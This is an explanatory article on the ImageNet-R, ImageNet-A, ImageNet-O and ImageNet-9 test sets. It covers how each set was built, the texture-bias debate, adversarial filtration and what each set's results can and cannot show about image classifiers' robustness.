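# ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-9: what each test set measures in image classifiers

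## ImageNet classifiers and the four test sets

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-9 are test sets for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and several other institutions published them in 2019 and 2020. By then, classifiers scored so well on the standard test that some people called them superhuman, but they did badly on pictures unlike those in their training data. ImageNet-R shows familiar objects as drawings, toys and sculptures. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that researchers chose because a widely used classifier got them wrong. ImageNet-O contains objects that belong to none of the classifier's categories. For ImageNet-9, researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

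### ImageNet-1K and its validation set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a database of English words that files each concept under broader ones, such as "beagle" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The full collection has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. Most research uses ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places. It comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010 and, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), drew entrants from more than fifty institutions.

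The organisers' page for the 2012 ImageNet contest lists 1.2 million training images (ImageNet, 2012). To test the entries, the organisers gathered another 150,000 photographs from Flickr and search engines, labelled them by hand and removed any that duplicated a training image. They released a random 50,000 with labels as validation data and withheld the labels of the other 100,000. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), researchers normally report results on the 50,000 validation images, known as the standard validation set, because the withheld labels are still not public.

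Given an image, an ImageNet-1K classifier computes 1,000 numbers, one for each class. Researchers call them scores or logits. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, its softmax probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest score, which also has the highest probability. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the prediction matches the label. The 2012 contest instead allowed five guesses per image, so that an entry would not lose points for naming a second object that was also in the picture.

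The highest of the 1,000 probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, often serves as a measure of the classifier's confidence. But because the probabilities must add up to 1 and there is no output for "none of these", the classifier still assigns a class to a photograph of something off the list, sometimes with a very high probability.

Most of the experiments on the four test sets use a ResNet (residual network), which computes its scores by passing small filters over the image in layer after layer. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and about 25 million adjustable parameters. A vision Transformer instead cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. CLIP is a family of models trained to match web images with their captions, so they can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet labels. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are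 still used to evaluate CLIP models; *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes both among its 15 evaluation datasets.

### How a high validation score can mislead

The validation images came from the same kinds of sources as the training images, and people selected them in much the same way. A pattern that helps a classifier label the training images will therefore tend to help on the validation images too, even if it has nothing to do with the object.

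A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object. The usual example is grass in photographs of cows. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, point out that cows tend to appear on green pasture, so a model may predict "cow" mainly from the grass. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cow photographs, in both the training and validation sets, show grass. A classifier that recognised cows only by their grass could still get 95% of the validation cows right, a score close to that of a classifier that had learned the animal's shape. Photographs of cows on beaches would distinguish the two classifiers, but the validation set has hardly any. Hendrycks and colleagues also noticed less obvious cues, including snow for shovels and feeders for hummingbirds.

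Using the background is sometimes reasonable. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) notes that people also use context, and that it may be necessary when the object is blurred. But the validation score doesn't show how much a model depends on context, so it can't predict how the model will perform when the context changes.

The validation set is also narrow in style. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Models can score lower even on a close copy of the validation set, though how much lower is disputed. The paper describes how other researchers tried to build a new validation set by repeating the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11–14% across a wide range of models. A later analysis attributed much of this to statistical bias in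 how the new images were chosen, and put the drop at 3.6% after correcting for it.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the joint probability $P(x, y)$ differs between training and testing. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes two common forms.

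In a covariate shift, the images change but the labels keep their meaning, so $P(x)$ differs while $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the image, stays the same. For example, a cartoon of a lighthouse is still labelled "lighthouse". In a semantic shift, the test images show classes that were absent from training, so the training and test sets share no labels. Images of bicycles are a semantic shift for a system trained without any. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes. Both can occur at once, as in a cartoon of an unfamiliar object.

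ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A keep ImageNet's labels, so *Prompting without Panic* (2025) classifies both as "non-semantic" shifts. But a model might fail on a plush lion because the texture is wrong, and on a photograph of a real lion because the animal is half hidden, and there is no obvious reason why one remedy should fix both. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each dataset as its own family, largely because risks and remedies differ even between shifts of the same type.

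ImageNet-O tests semantic shift. By design, it contains none of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, and its images come from the rest of ImageNet so that they otherwise look much like those in ImageNet-1K.

ImageNet-9 fits the scheme less neatly because it consists of edited versions of ImageNet's own images. Pasting a bird onto a different background is an artificial covariate shift, since the image changes but the label stays correct. However, some versions remove the bird altogether and keep the label "bird". The label then no longer describes anything visible, and these versions test how well a classifier can infer it from the background.

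The two kinds of shift can also be hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues observe that a classifier with only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle", may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count either as a new class or as an unusual example of a known one. They found this problem in practice in ImageNet-O, which contains images of "pastry dough" although ImageNet-1K has a class called "dough".

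Some authors use "semantic shift" more loosely. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it through the relation between inputs and targets and does not require new classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues apply the phrase to French storefronts whose architecture differs from that of North American ones, though the types of business are the same. ImageNet-O differs from the other test sets in having semantic shift in the stricter sense, which requires new classes.

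### The four sets side by side

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a confidence score separates unknown objects from known ones. The BG-gap is the drop in a model's accuracy when objects are placed on backgrounds from a random class instead of random backgrounds from their own class.

| | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the paper | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 |
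| Authors | Hendrycks and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
| Test images | 30,000 | 7,500 | 2,000 | 4,050 in each of eight versions |
| Classes | 200 from ImageNet-1K | 200 from ImageNet-1K | None from ImageNet-1K; 200 of its classes define what is known | Nine broad classes, built from 370 in ImageNet-1K |
| Source of the images | Mainly Flickr, plus an existing set of line drawings | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | The full ImageNet without the 1,000 classes | ImageNet |
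| Edited? | No | No | No | Yes, in seven of the eight versions |
| Selected by a model? | No | Yes, by ResNet-50s | Yes, by a ResNet-50 | No |
| Question | Does the classifier recognise objects in artistic and other non-photographic form? | Does it recognise objects in photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong? | Is it less confident about objects outside its classes? | How far does it depend on the background? |
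| Metric | Top-1 accuracy (or error) | Top-1 accuracy | AUPR | BG-gap, and accuracy on each version |

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were built by adversarial filtration, an unusual method in which a model selects the test images. That model was ResNet-50, so the difficulty of both sets is partly relative to it. People chose the images in ImageNet-R.

### Which 200 classes, and why it matters

Three of the sets use 200 of the 1,000 classes, but not the same 200.

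Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ImageNet-A to include only inexcusable mistakes. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is better evidence of a classifier's faults than confusing Norwich terriers with Norfolk terriers, which are separate classes in ImageNet-1K. They also avoided rare classes ("snow leopard"), products that had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral") and classes that often form the backdrop of a picture ("valley"). They avoided overlap between classes that tend to appear together, such as "bee", "bee house" and "honeycomb".

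The choice of classes for ImageNet-R reflected the same concern about inexcusable errors, but it also depended on finding enough pictures of each object. Renditions of strawberries, for example, are easier to find than renditions of radiators. Using all 1,000 classes would also have required annotators to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier, which would have put many wrong labels into the test set.

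ImageNet-O's images are not supposed to belong to any of its 200 classes. The classes instead define what counts as known, and a detector has to separate the 2,000 ImageNet-O images from about 10,000 ordinary validation images of those classes. The paper's brief explanation for choosing these classes is that they cover most of ImageNet-1K's broad categories. In the paper's printed lists, only about 60 classes appear in both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. Roughly 75 of ImageNet-A's classes are animals, compared with fewer than 20 of ImageNet-O's, many of which are household objects. ImageNet-O also includes "honeycomb", "pill bottle" and "pencil sharpener", which ImageNet-A leaves out because of overlap. Perhaps overlap matters less when a detector only has to decide whether an object is known.

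This affects what a score should be compared with, because clean accuracy, the accuracy on standard validation images, depends heavily on which classes are included. Xiao and colleagues report 77.6% for a ResNet-50 on the full 1,000 classes and 96.2% on the unedited images of ImageNet-9, where 116 dog classes merge into one and a wrong breed no longer counts as an error. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues measured 92.1% for a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images from ImageNet-R's 200 classes. For ImageNet-A's 200 classes, clean accuracy is usually 90% or more.

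The ResNet-50 that scored 92.1% on ordinary images of ImageNet-R's classes scored 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a loss of 56 percentage points. Starting from the familiar 77.6% for all ImageNet classes would give a loss of about 41 points, but would mix the effect of the drawings with the effect of an easier list of classes. For the same reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) restricted ImageNet to ImageNet-R's classes before plotting one accuracy against the other. Its measure of effective robustness, the accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what clean accuracy predicts, would make little sense otherwise.

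A classifier's result can also depend on which scores the tester counts. A standard model computes 1,000 scores, and the tester can compare all of them or only the 200 for the test set's classes. Suppose a photograph of a lynx scores 6 for "snow leopard", 5 for "lynx" and 4 for "Persian cat", with all other scores too low to matter much. Softmax over all 1,000 scores gives about 67% to "snow leopard", 24% to "lynx" and 9% to "Persian cat", so the prediction is wrong. But "snow leopard" isn't one of ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Softmax over only those classes gives about 73% to "lynx" and 27% to "Persian cat", so the prediction is right.

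As long as the true class is among the 200, this restriction can raise accuracy but never lower it, since the class with the highest of the 1,000 scores still has the highest of the 200. Confidence can rise or fall, which matters for ImageNet-O. Suppose a classifier gives an unknown object a score of 6 for a class outside the subset and 3 for each of two classes inside it. Removing the outside class lowers the maximum softmax probability from about 91% to 50%, so a detector based on confidence would give the object a much higher anomaly score.

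Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues filtered images for ImageNet-A with two kinds of ResNet-50. They trained one further on only the 200 ImageNet-A classes, while the other had 1,000 outputs, of which they used only those 200. The two had similar accuracy on clean images. Choosing from all 1,000 classes is harder, so ImageNet-A scores obtained that way aren't directly comparable with scores from models restricted to the 200.

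## ImageNet-R: known objects as drawings, toys and sculptures

ImageNet allowed only photographs, but for ImageNet-R (R for "renditions"), Hendrycks and colleagues collected paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other artistic versions of its objects. People recognise such pictures easily. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites psychological research in which people recognised line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs, and notes that some other primates can also recognise shapes in line drawings.

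### Collecting the images

Most of the images came from Flickr. The researchers searched for a class name together with a kind of rendition, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Other search words included "graffiti", "origami", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then picked out the results that were renditions of the class. Graduate students checked that each remaining image had the correct label and didn't also fit another class.

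Hendrycks and colleagues also took line drawings from an older test set, ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test their method of discouraging a network from relying on the colour and texture of small patches, so they needed images in which those cues were of little use. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes, about as many images as the standard validation set. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and all the sketches of "pirate ship", because that class had been collected incorrectly.

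ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 200 classes. If ImageNet-Sketch's drawings are spread evenly over its classes, about 10,000 of them belong to these 200, so up to a third of ImageNet-R could be line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. A model's scores on the two test sets are therefore not independent evidence.

The ImageNet-R entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, wrongly states that the researchers kept only images that ResNet-50 models misclassified. The paper describes no such step, and a ResNet-50 classifies more than a third of the images correctly. That description fits ImageNet-A much better.

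The class list from Hendrycks and colleagues also fits poorly with their aim of counting only inexcusable errors. It contains 31 dog breeds, including "toy poodle" and "standard poodle", and "collie" and "border collie". A classifier gets the same penalty for mistaking a cartoon of a toy poodle for a standard poodle as for mistaking it for a fire engine.

### The baseline result

The ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the 10,000 ordinary validation photographs of these classes, or roughly 790, and 63.9% of the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R, or about 19,200. A ResNet-152, with more than twice as many parameters, still gets 58.7% of the renditions wrong.

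Guessing at random among 200 classes would give an error of 99.5%, so the network does apply a good deal of what it learned from photographs to renditions. But it still loses most of its accuracy, while a person who knows what a lighthouse looks like rarely has to learn separately how to recognize a drawing of one.

### The texture-bias hypothesis

Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-R with the texture-bias hypothesis in mind. According to this hypothesis, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNets, when trained on ImageNet, recognise objects mainly by surface patterns such as fur or scales, whereas people mainly use shape. A network that recognised lions by their fur would struggle to recognise a bronze statue of one.

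The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They showed people and four CNNs ordinary pictures of objects, then black silhouettes and edge drawings of the same objects. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and worse still on the edge drawings. But Geirhos and colleagues saw a problem with this result, because the networks had never trained on anything like a silhouette or an edge drawing, and CNNs tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, whatever cues they contain.

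They therefore made pictures in which shape and texture indicated different classes. With style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, they could give a cat the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly before they were combined. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories, including "cat" and "elephant". The human participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

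The usual summary of the results is the shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the class of the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the class of the texture. Suppose that a network gives 20 answers that match the shape, 60 that match the texture and 20 that match neither. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%, because the 20 other answers drop out.

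People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages exclude images where the answer matched neither class. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

They also found that the bias depended on the training data. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%, although its architecture was the same. They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show how an object's parts are arranged. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10% of repainted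 images when it was trained and tested on those. Ordinary ImageNet therefore doesn't require a network to learn much about overall shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. When they trained CNNs on images with conflicting shape and texture, the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Architecture had only small effects on the texture bias of ImageNet-trained networks, while altering the training images through data augmentation had a much larger one.

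### The case against texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict experiment exaggerated the difference between people and networks.

One of their objections is that the "textures" contained shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had often used pictures of many copies of the object, so the texture of a bottle could be a picture of many bottles, and style transfer could copy their outlines into the new image. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows more examples of textures that contain outlines.

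Burgert and colleagues also point out that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested a version with no texture in the background. This change raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did on the original test, which suggests that the score depends partly on how the test images are made, and not only on what a network has learned about shape.

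The human participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape when they were unsure.

Burgert and colleagues also object more generally that a network might favour texture when it conflicts with shape, yet still need shape to recognise a normal photograph. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested the networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories, with written class names in place of icons. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disturbs the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that largely preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

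The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and three of the networks retained.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (vision Transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

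The 6 × 6 result is hard to explain if the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on texture. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to still show a texture such as fur after it is moved, yet the network lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mostly on local shape, meaning the contours and parts of an object.

The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured that the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Removing most of one cue will naturally do more damage than removing half of another. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could interfere with a network's predictions. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures is safer.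 People lost about 2% of their accuracy when the pictures were smoothed, and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network seems to depend on fine texture more than people do.

The claim that texture bias is built into CNNs looks weak. The original experiments showed that training could reverse it, and the modern ResNet-50 in the table does far better on shuffled pictures than the basic one. A ResNet-50 with basic ImageNet training does still depend more than people do on small-scale detail. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, since a contour inside a crowd of bottles is part of the "texture" in one experiment and would count as "local shape" in the other.

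ImageNet-R can't settle whether networks rely on texture or on local shape. Hendrycks and colleagues treat its results as evidence of texture bias, partly because training on images with distorted textures lowered the error. But a cartoon lion drawn without fur usually has simplified eyes, mouth and paws too. A network that relied on local shape could also fail on the cartoon, and training on distorted images might help it for that reason.

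### What a failure on ImageNet-R can mean

Proportions, posture and background can change along with texture and local shape. A plush lion might have an oversized head, orange fabric for fur and a sitting posture that real lions seldom adopt, and it might be on a bed. If a classifier labels it a teddy bear, any of these could be the cause, or several together. Geirhos and colleagues turned to cue-conflict images because their silhouettes had this kind of problem, and ImageNet-R has it on a larger scale.

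The mixture also varies from one rendition to another. *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark for programs that locate objects in images, took several of its categories from ImageNet-R and ordered them by how much detail they lose. Paintings come first because they can be fairly realistic. Handmade objects such as origami and toys change the material, cartoons and tattoos lose more detail, and line drawings lose both colour and texture. ImageNet-R combines all of these into a single accuracy, so two classifiers could both score 40% even if one does equally well on toys and sketches and the other recognises most of the toys and hardly any sketches.

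*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) criticises ImageNet-R for not distinguishing between its kinds of rendition. It offers ImageNet-D as an alternative, which adapts an existing collection to ImageNet's classes and separates paintings, clip art, sketches and other domains. However, results on ImageNet-R correlated above 0.8 with results on every ImageNet-D domain except "Real", where the correlation was almost zero. ImageNet-R's combined score therefore seems to reflect some general ability to handle renditions, though it doesn't show what that ability consists of.

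Converting photographs automatically gives more control. Salvador's *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing* describes two test sets made by turning ImageNet images into cartoons and coloured-pencil drawings. The object, its pose and its surroundings come from the original photograph, so any loss of accuracy must come from the conversion. However, the results are less like real illustrations. An illustrator might give a lion a huge head and stand it on two legs, which this kind of conversion wouldn't do.

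### How many of the images are really renditions?

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a study of renditions in CLIP's training data. They sorted mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Images with elements of both, or of neither, counted as ambiguous. The researchers did the same for other test sets.

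| 1,000 images from each set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| Standard validation set | 934 | 16 | 50 |

If the sample is representative, ImageNet-R contains about 660 natural images and 3,600 ambiguous ones. The labels depend on quick judgements. A rough classifier suggested a label for each image, and an annotator working in batches of 25 confirmed or changed it. For the 19,000 web images in the same project, one annotator labelled 750 to 1,000 an hour, roughly one every four seconds, and later went over them again. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the web images, and the majority vote matched the original label on 93%. That agreement is good, but it doesn't directly test the labels on ImageNet-R.

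Some of the ambiguous images are still renditions in the ordinary sense, which is what ImageNet-R's creators were looking for. Under the labelling rules, a tattoo is ambiguous if the person's hand or back is clearly visible, and so is a sculpture with real objects around it.

To label all 30,000 images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers on hand-labelled web images. They chose two of these classifiers and marked an image as ambiguous when the two disagreed. At the default settings, 64.4% of ImageNet-R images were labelled as renditions, 9.8% as natural and 25.8% as ambiguous. They then tightened the settings until 98% of the images assigned to a category in a validation sample belonged there. This reduced the renditions to 15,847 images (52.8%), which became their cleaned version of ImageNet-R and still cover all 200 classes.

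Most of the reduction comes from the strict settings, so it doesn't show that nearly half of ImageNet-R doesn't belong there. On the hand-labelled sample, the strict classifier found only 60% of the true renditions. Since 85.9% of the sample were renditions, we would expect it to keep about 52% of the images, which is almost exactly what it kept. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also describe ImageNet-R as considerably contaminated, meaning that at least 5% of it comes from the opposite domain. The default classifiers' results support that figure, but the researchers' hand count of 2.2% doesn't, and the hand count is probably more reliable.

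The natural images make the ResNet-50 baseline look slightly better at renditions than it is. If ResNet-50 errs on them at the same 7.9% rate as on ordinary photographs, removing them would raise its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to about 65%. If the ambiguous images were just as easy, which seems unlikely, removing both groups would raise it to about 73%.

ImageNet contains some drawings despite its photographs-only rule. The strict classifiers marked 0.4% of the training set, or about 5,000 images, as renditions. To test whether these images affected performance, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of ImageNet filtered to keep natural images and compared them with networks trained on random selections of similar size. They found no significant difference in performance on either renditions or photographs.

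## ImageNet-A: photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong

Classifiers also fail on ordinary photographs of the classes they were trained to recognize. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 such photographs for ImageNet-A by adversarial filtration, using ResNet-50s as the filter. Language researchers had already used this method on text datasets, but mostly to remove the easiest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed examples of medium difficulty and kept only the hardest.

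### How the filter works

The researchers started with pictures that other people had already labelled. They took animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website with millions of wildlife pictures that users post and identify, and photographs of objects from Flickr, where users tag their pictures. They found more through DuckDuckGo, a search engine.

Two ResNet-50s then classified every picture, choosing only among the 200 classes. Each was run on ten crops per picture: the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of those five. The researchers deleted a picture if any crop gave the correct answer, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. For example, they would delete a picture of a dragonfly if a network gave 45% to "grasshopper" and 30% to "dragonfly", even though the prediction was wrong.

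Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were very common, so the researchers kept at most 15 pictures for each mistake. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then went through the rest and chose clear pictures that showed only one class.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for dragonflies.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
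| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11% |
| After the limit of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 16% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 6% |

About one photograph in a thousand made it into ImageNet-A. The students could have chosen hundreds more dragonflies with more time. The mistakes were also varied. If a "confusion" means one true class paired with one predicted class, the classifier must have given at least 97 different wrong answers for the 1,452 pictures, nearly half of the 199 possible.

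The filter needs a very large pool of pictures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran a simplified version with a single ResNet-50 on the 10,000 standard validation images of ImageNet-A's classes. Only 2.3% passed, roughly one per class. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' remark that some classes would have been empty if they had filtered ImageNet's own test images. Without the 15% rule, 3.3% would have passed, so the rule removes about a third of the pictures that the network gets wrong on all ten crops.

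Of the iNaturalist dragonfly photographs, 11% remained after filtering, even though two networks had to misclassify each one. Dragonflies may be an unusually hard class. People's wildlife photographs may also be harder to classify than ImageNet's, or more of them may be mislabeled.

The paper's appendix prints two different lists of ImageNet-A classes. One includes "snow leopard", a class the researchers say they avoided, and the same 31 dog breeds as ImageNet-R. The other begins with "stingray", includes only five dog breeds, and fits their description.

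### Adversarial examples without changed pixels

"Adversarial example" usually refers to a picture that someone has altered to fool a classifier. The attacker starts with a photograph $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly as $y$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x + \delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\lVert \delta \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, for example, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit $\varepsilon$ is often so small that a person can't see the change.

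Hendrycks and colleagues searched existing photographs for ones that made a model fail, rather than altering a photograph until it did, and called the results natural adversarial examples. An ImageNet-A photograph isn't paired with a nearly identical one that the classifier gets right, so an error on it isn't evidence that tiny changes can make the classifier fail. Defences against pixel changes don't necessarily help on ImageNet-A, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist them scored 1.7%, slightly worse than an ordinary one.

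### Why other networks fail too

The ResNet-50 models used to filter the photographs score about 0% on ImageNet-A, below random guessing, because the researchers removed every photograph those models classified correctly. This score therefore doesn't measure how well ResNet-50 handles difficult photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, which classified 2.17% of the pictures correctly. DenseNet-121, a CNN with a different design, got 2.16%, and AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, got 1.77%. Clean accuracy on the same classes is usually at least 90%.

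ImageNet-A is useful as a general test because its photographs also fool other networks. If the filter had only picked up the quirks of two particular networks, a newly trained ResNet-50 should have classified most of the pictures correctly. This transfer was not guaranteed, since adversarial examples made by changing pixels mostly fool networks from the same family, and filtered text examples often fail to fool other language models, even weaker ones. ImageNet-A's photographs were also hard for vision Transformers, which work quite differently from ResNets, although the best of these reached 28.2% accuracy.

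However, transfer only shows that the networks fail for a common reason. They learned from the same photographs, so they may have learned to rely on the same misleading cues. They would also all fail if the object were too small to make out or the label were wrong. We can attribute the errors to the classifiers only if we know that the objects in the pictures are recognisable.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, but they don't say how many people took part, how many pictures they saw or what choices they had. Graduate students had memorised the classes and selected the pictures. If the same students supplied the estimate, they had an advantage over other people.

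The paper also uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how much ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet. To calculate it, researchers run two sets of pictures through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and record a long list of internal values for each picture. They then summarise each set by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those values, and compute

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

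An FID of 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The FID between ImageNet's validation and test sets is about 0.99, compared with 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. ImageNet-A is clearly different, but the FID doesn't show how. If the comparison used the whole validation set, as the paper's wording suggests, some of the distance comes from comparing 200 classes with 1,000. FID also tends to be higher for smaller image sets.

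### The mistakes that the researchers noticed

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described the mistakes that stood out. Networks seemed to apply some labels to anything vaguely similar. They used "sundial" for metal objects, "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) for thin lines spreading from a point, and "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles. They also misclassified keyboards and calculators as digital clocks.

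Colour and texture also seemed to mislead the classifiers, for example in photographs of dragonflies. In one demonstration, a network misclassified a picture as a banana with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed the colours.

Other errors seemed to come from the surroundings. Networks associated wood with nails, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Predictions could also change erratically between frames of a single scene. Those for a swimming American alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

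These observations suggest possible explanations, but the researchers didn't count how often each type of mistake occurred. Even a count wouldn't show how often classifiers make these mistakes in general, because the limit of 15 per confusion deliberately reduced the number of the most common ones. It's also hard to tell what caused an error by looking at the image. When a network labels a picture with a wooden background "nail", the cause may be the wood or something thin and grey in the foreground. Testing this properly requires changing the background while leaving the object alone, as in ImageNet-9.

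### Cropping out the background

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that backgrounds mattered more than others had assumed. They compared ImageNet's stingrays and red foxes with those in ImageNet-A. ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some in ImageNet-A are on a shore or in the air. The foxes in ImageNet-A often fill much less of the picture. They found larger, more cluttered and more unusual backgrounds in other ImageNet-A classes too.

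They also made heatmaps that show which parts of a picture contributed most to a network's answer. The network classified only 6% of 100 random ImageNet-A photographs correctly. In roughly 70% of its errors, the highlighted area didn't overlap with the object. The researchers judged the overlap by eye, and heatmaps are imprecise, but the result fits their suspicion.

For a more direct test, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph. The researchers cropped the photographs to these boxes and ran several networks on them without further training. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet, and EfficientNet-B7 is a larger and more accurate CNN. AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples (images with altered pixels) to the training data.

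| Accuracy (%) | Whole photograph | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8 | 29.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 59.6 |

Some of ResNet-50's improvement comes from how the pictures were selected. ResNet-50 got all of them wrong in their original form, so almost any change to them could only help it. The other networks in the table weren't used to select the pictures, and they still gained between 11 and 29 percentage points.

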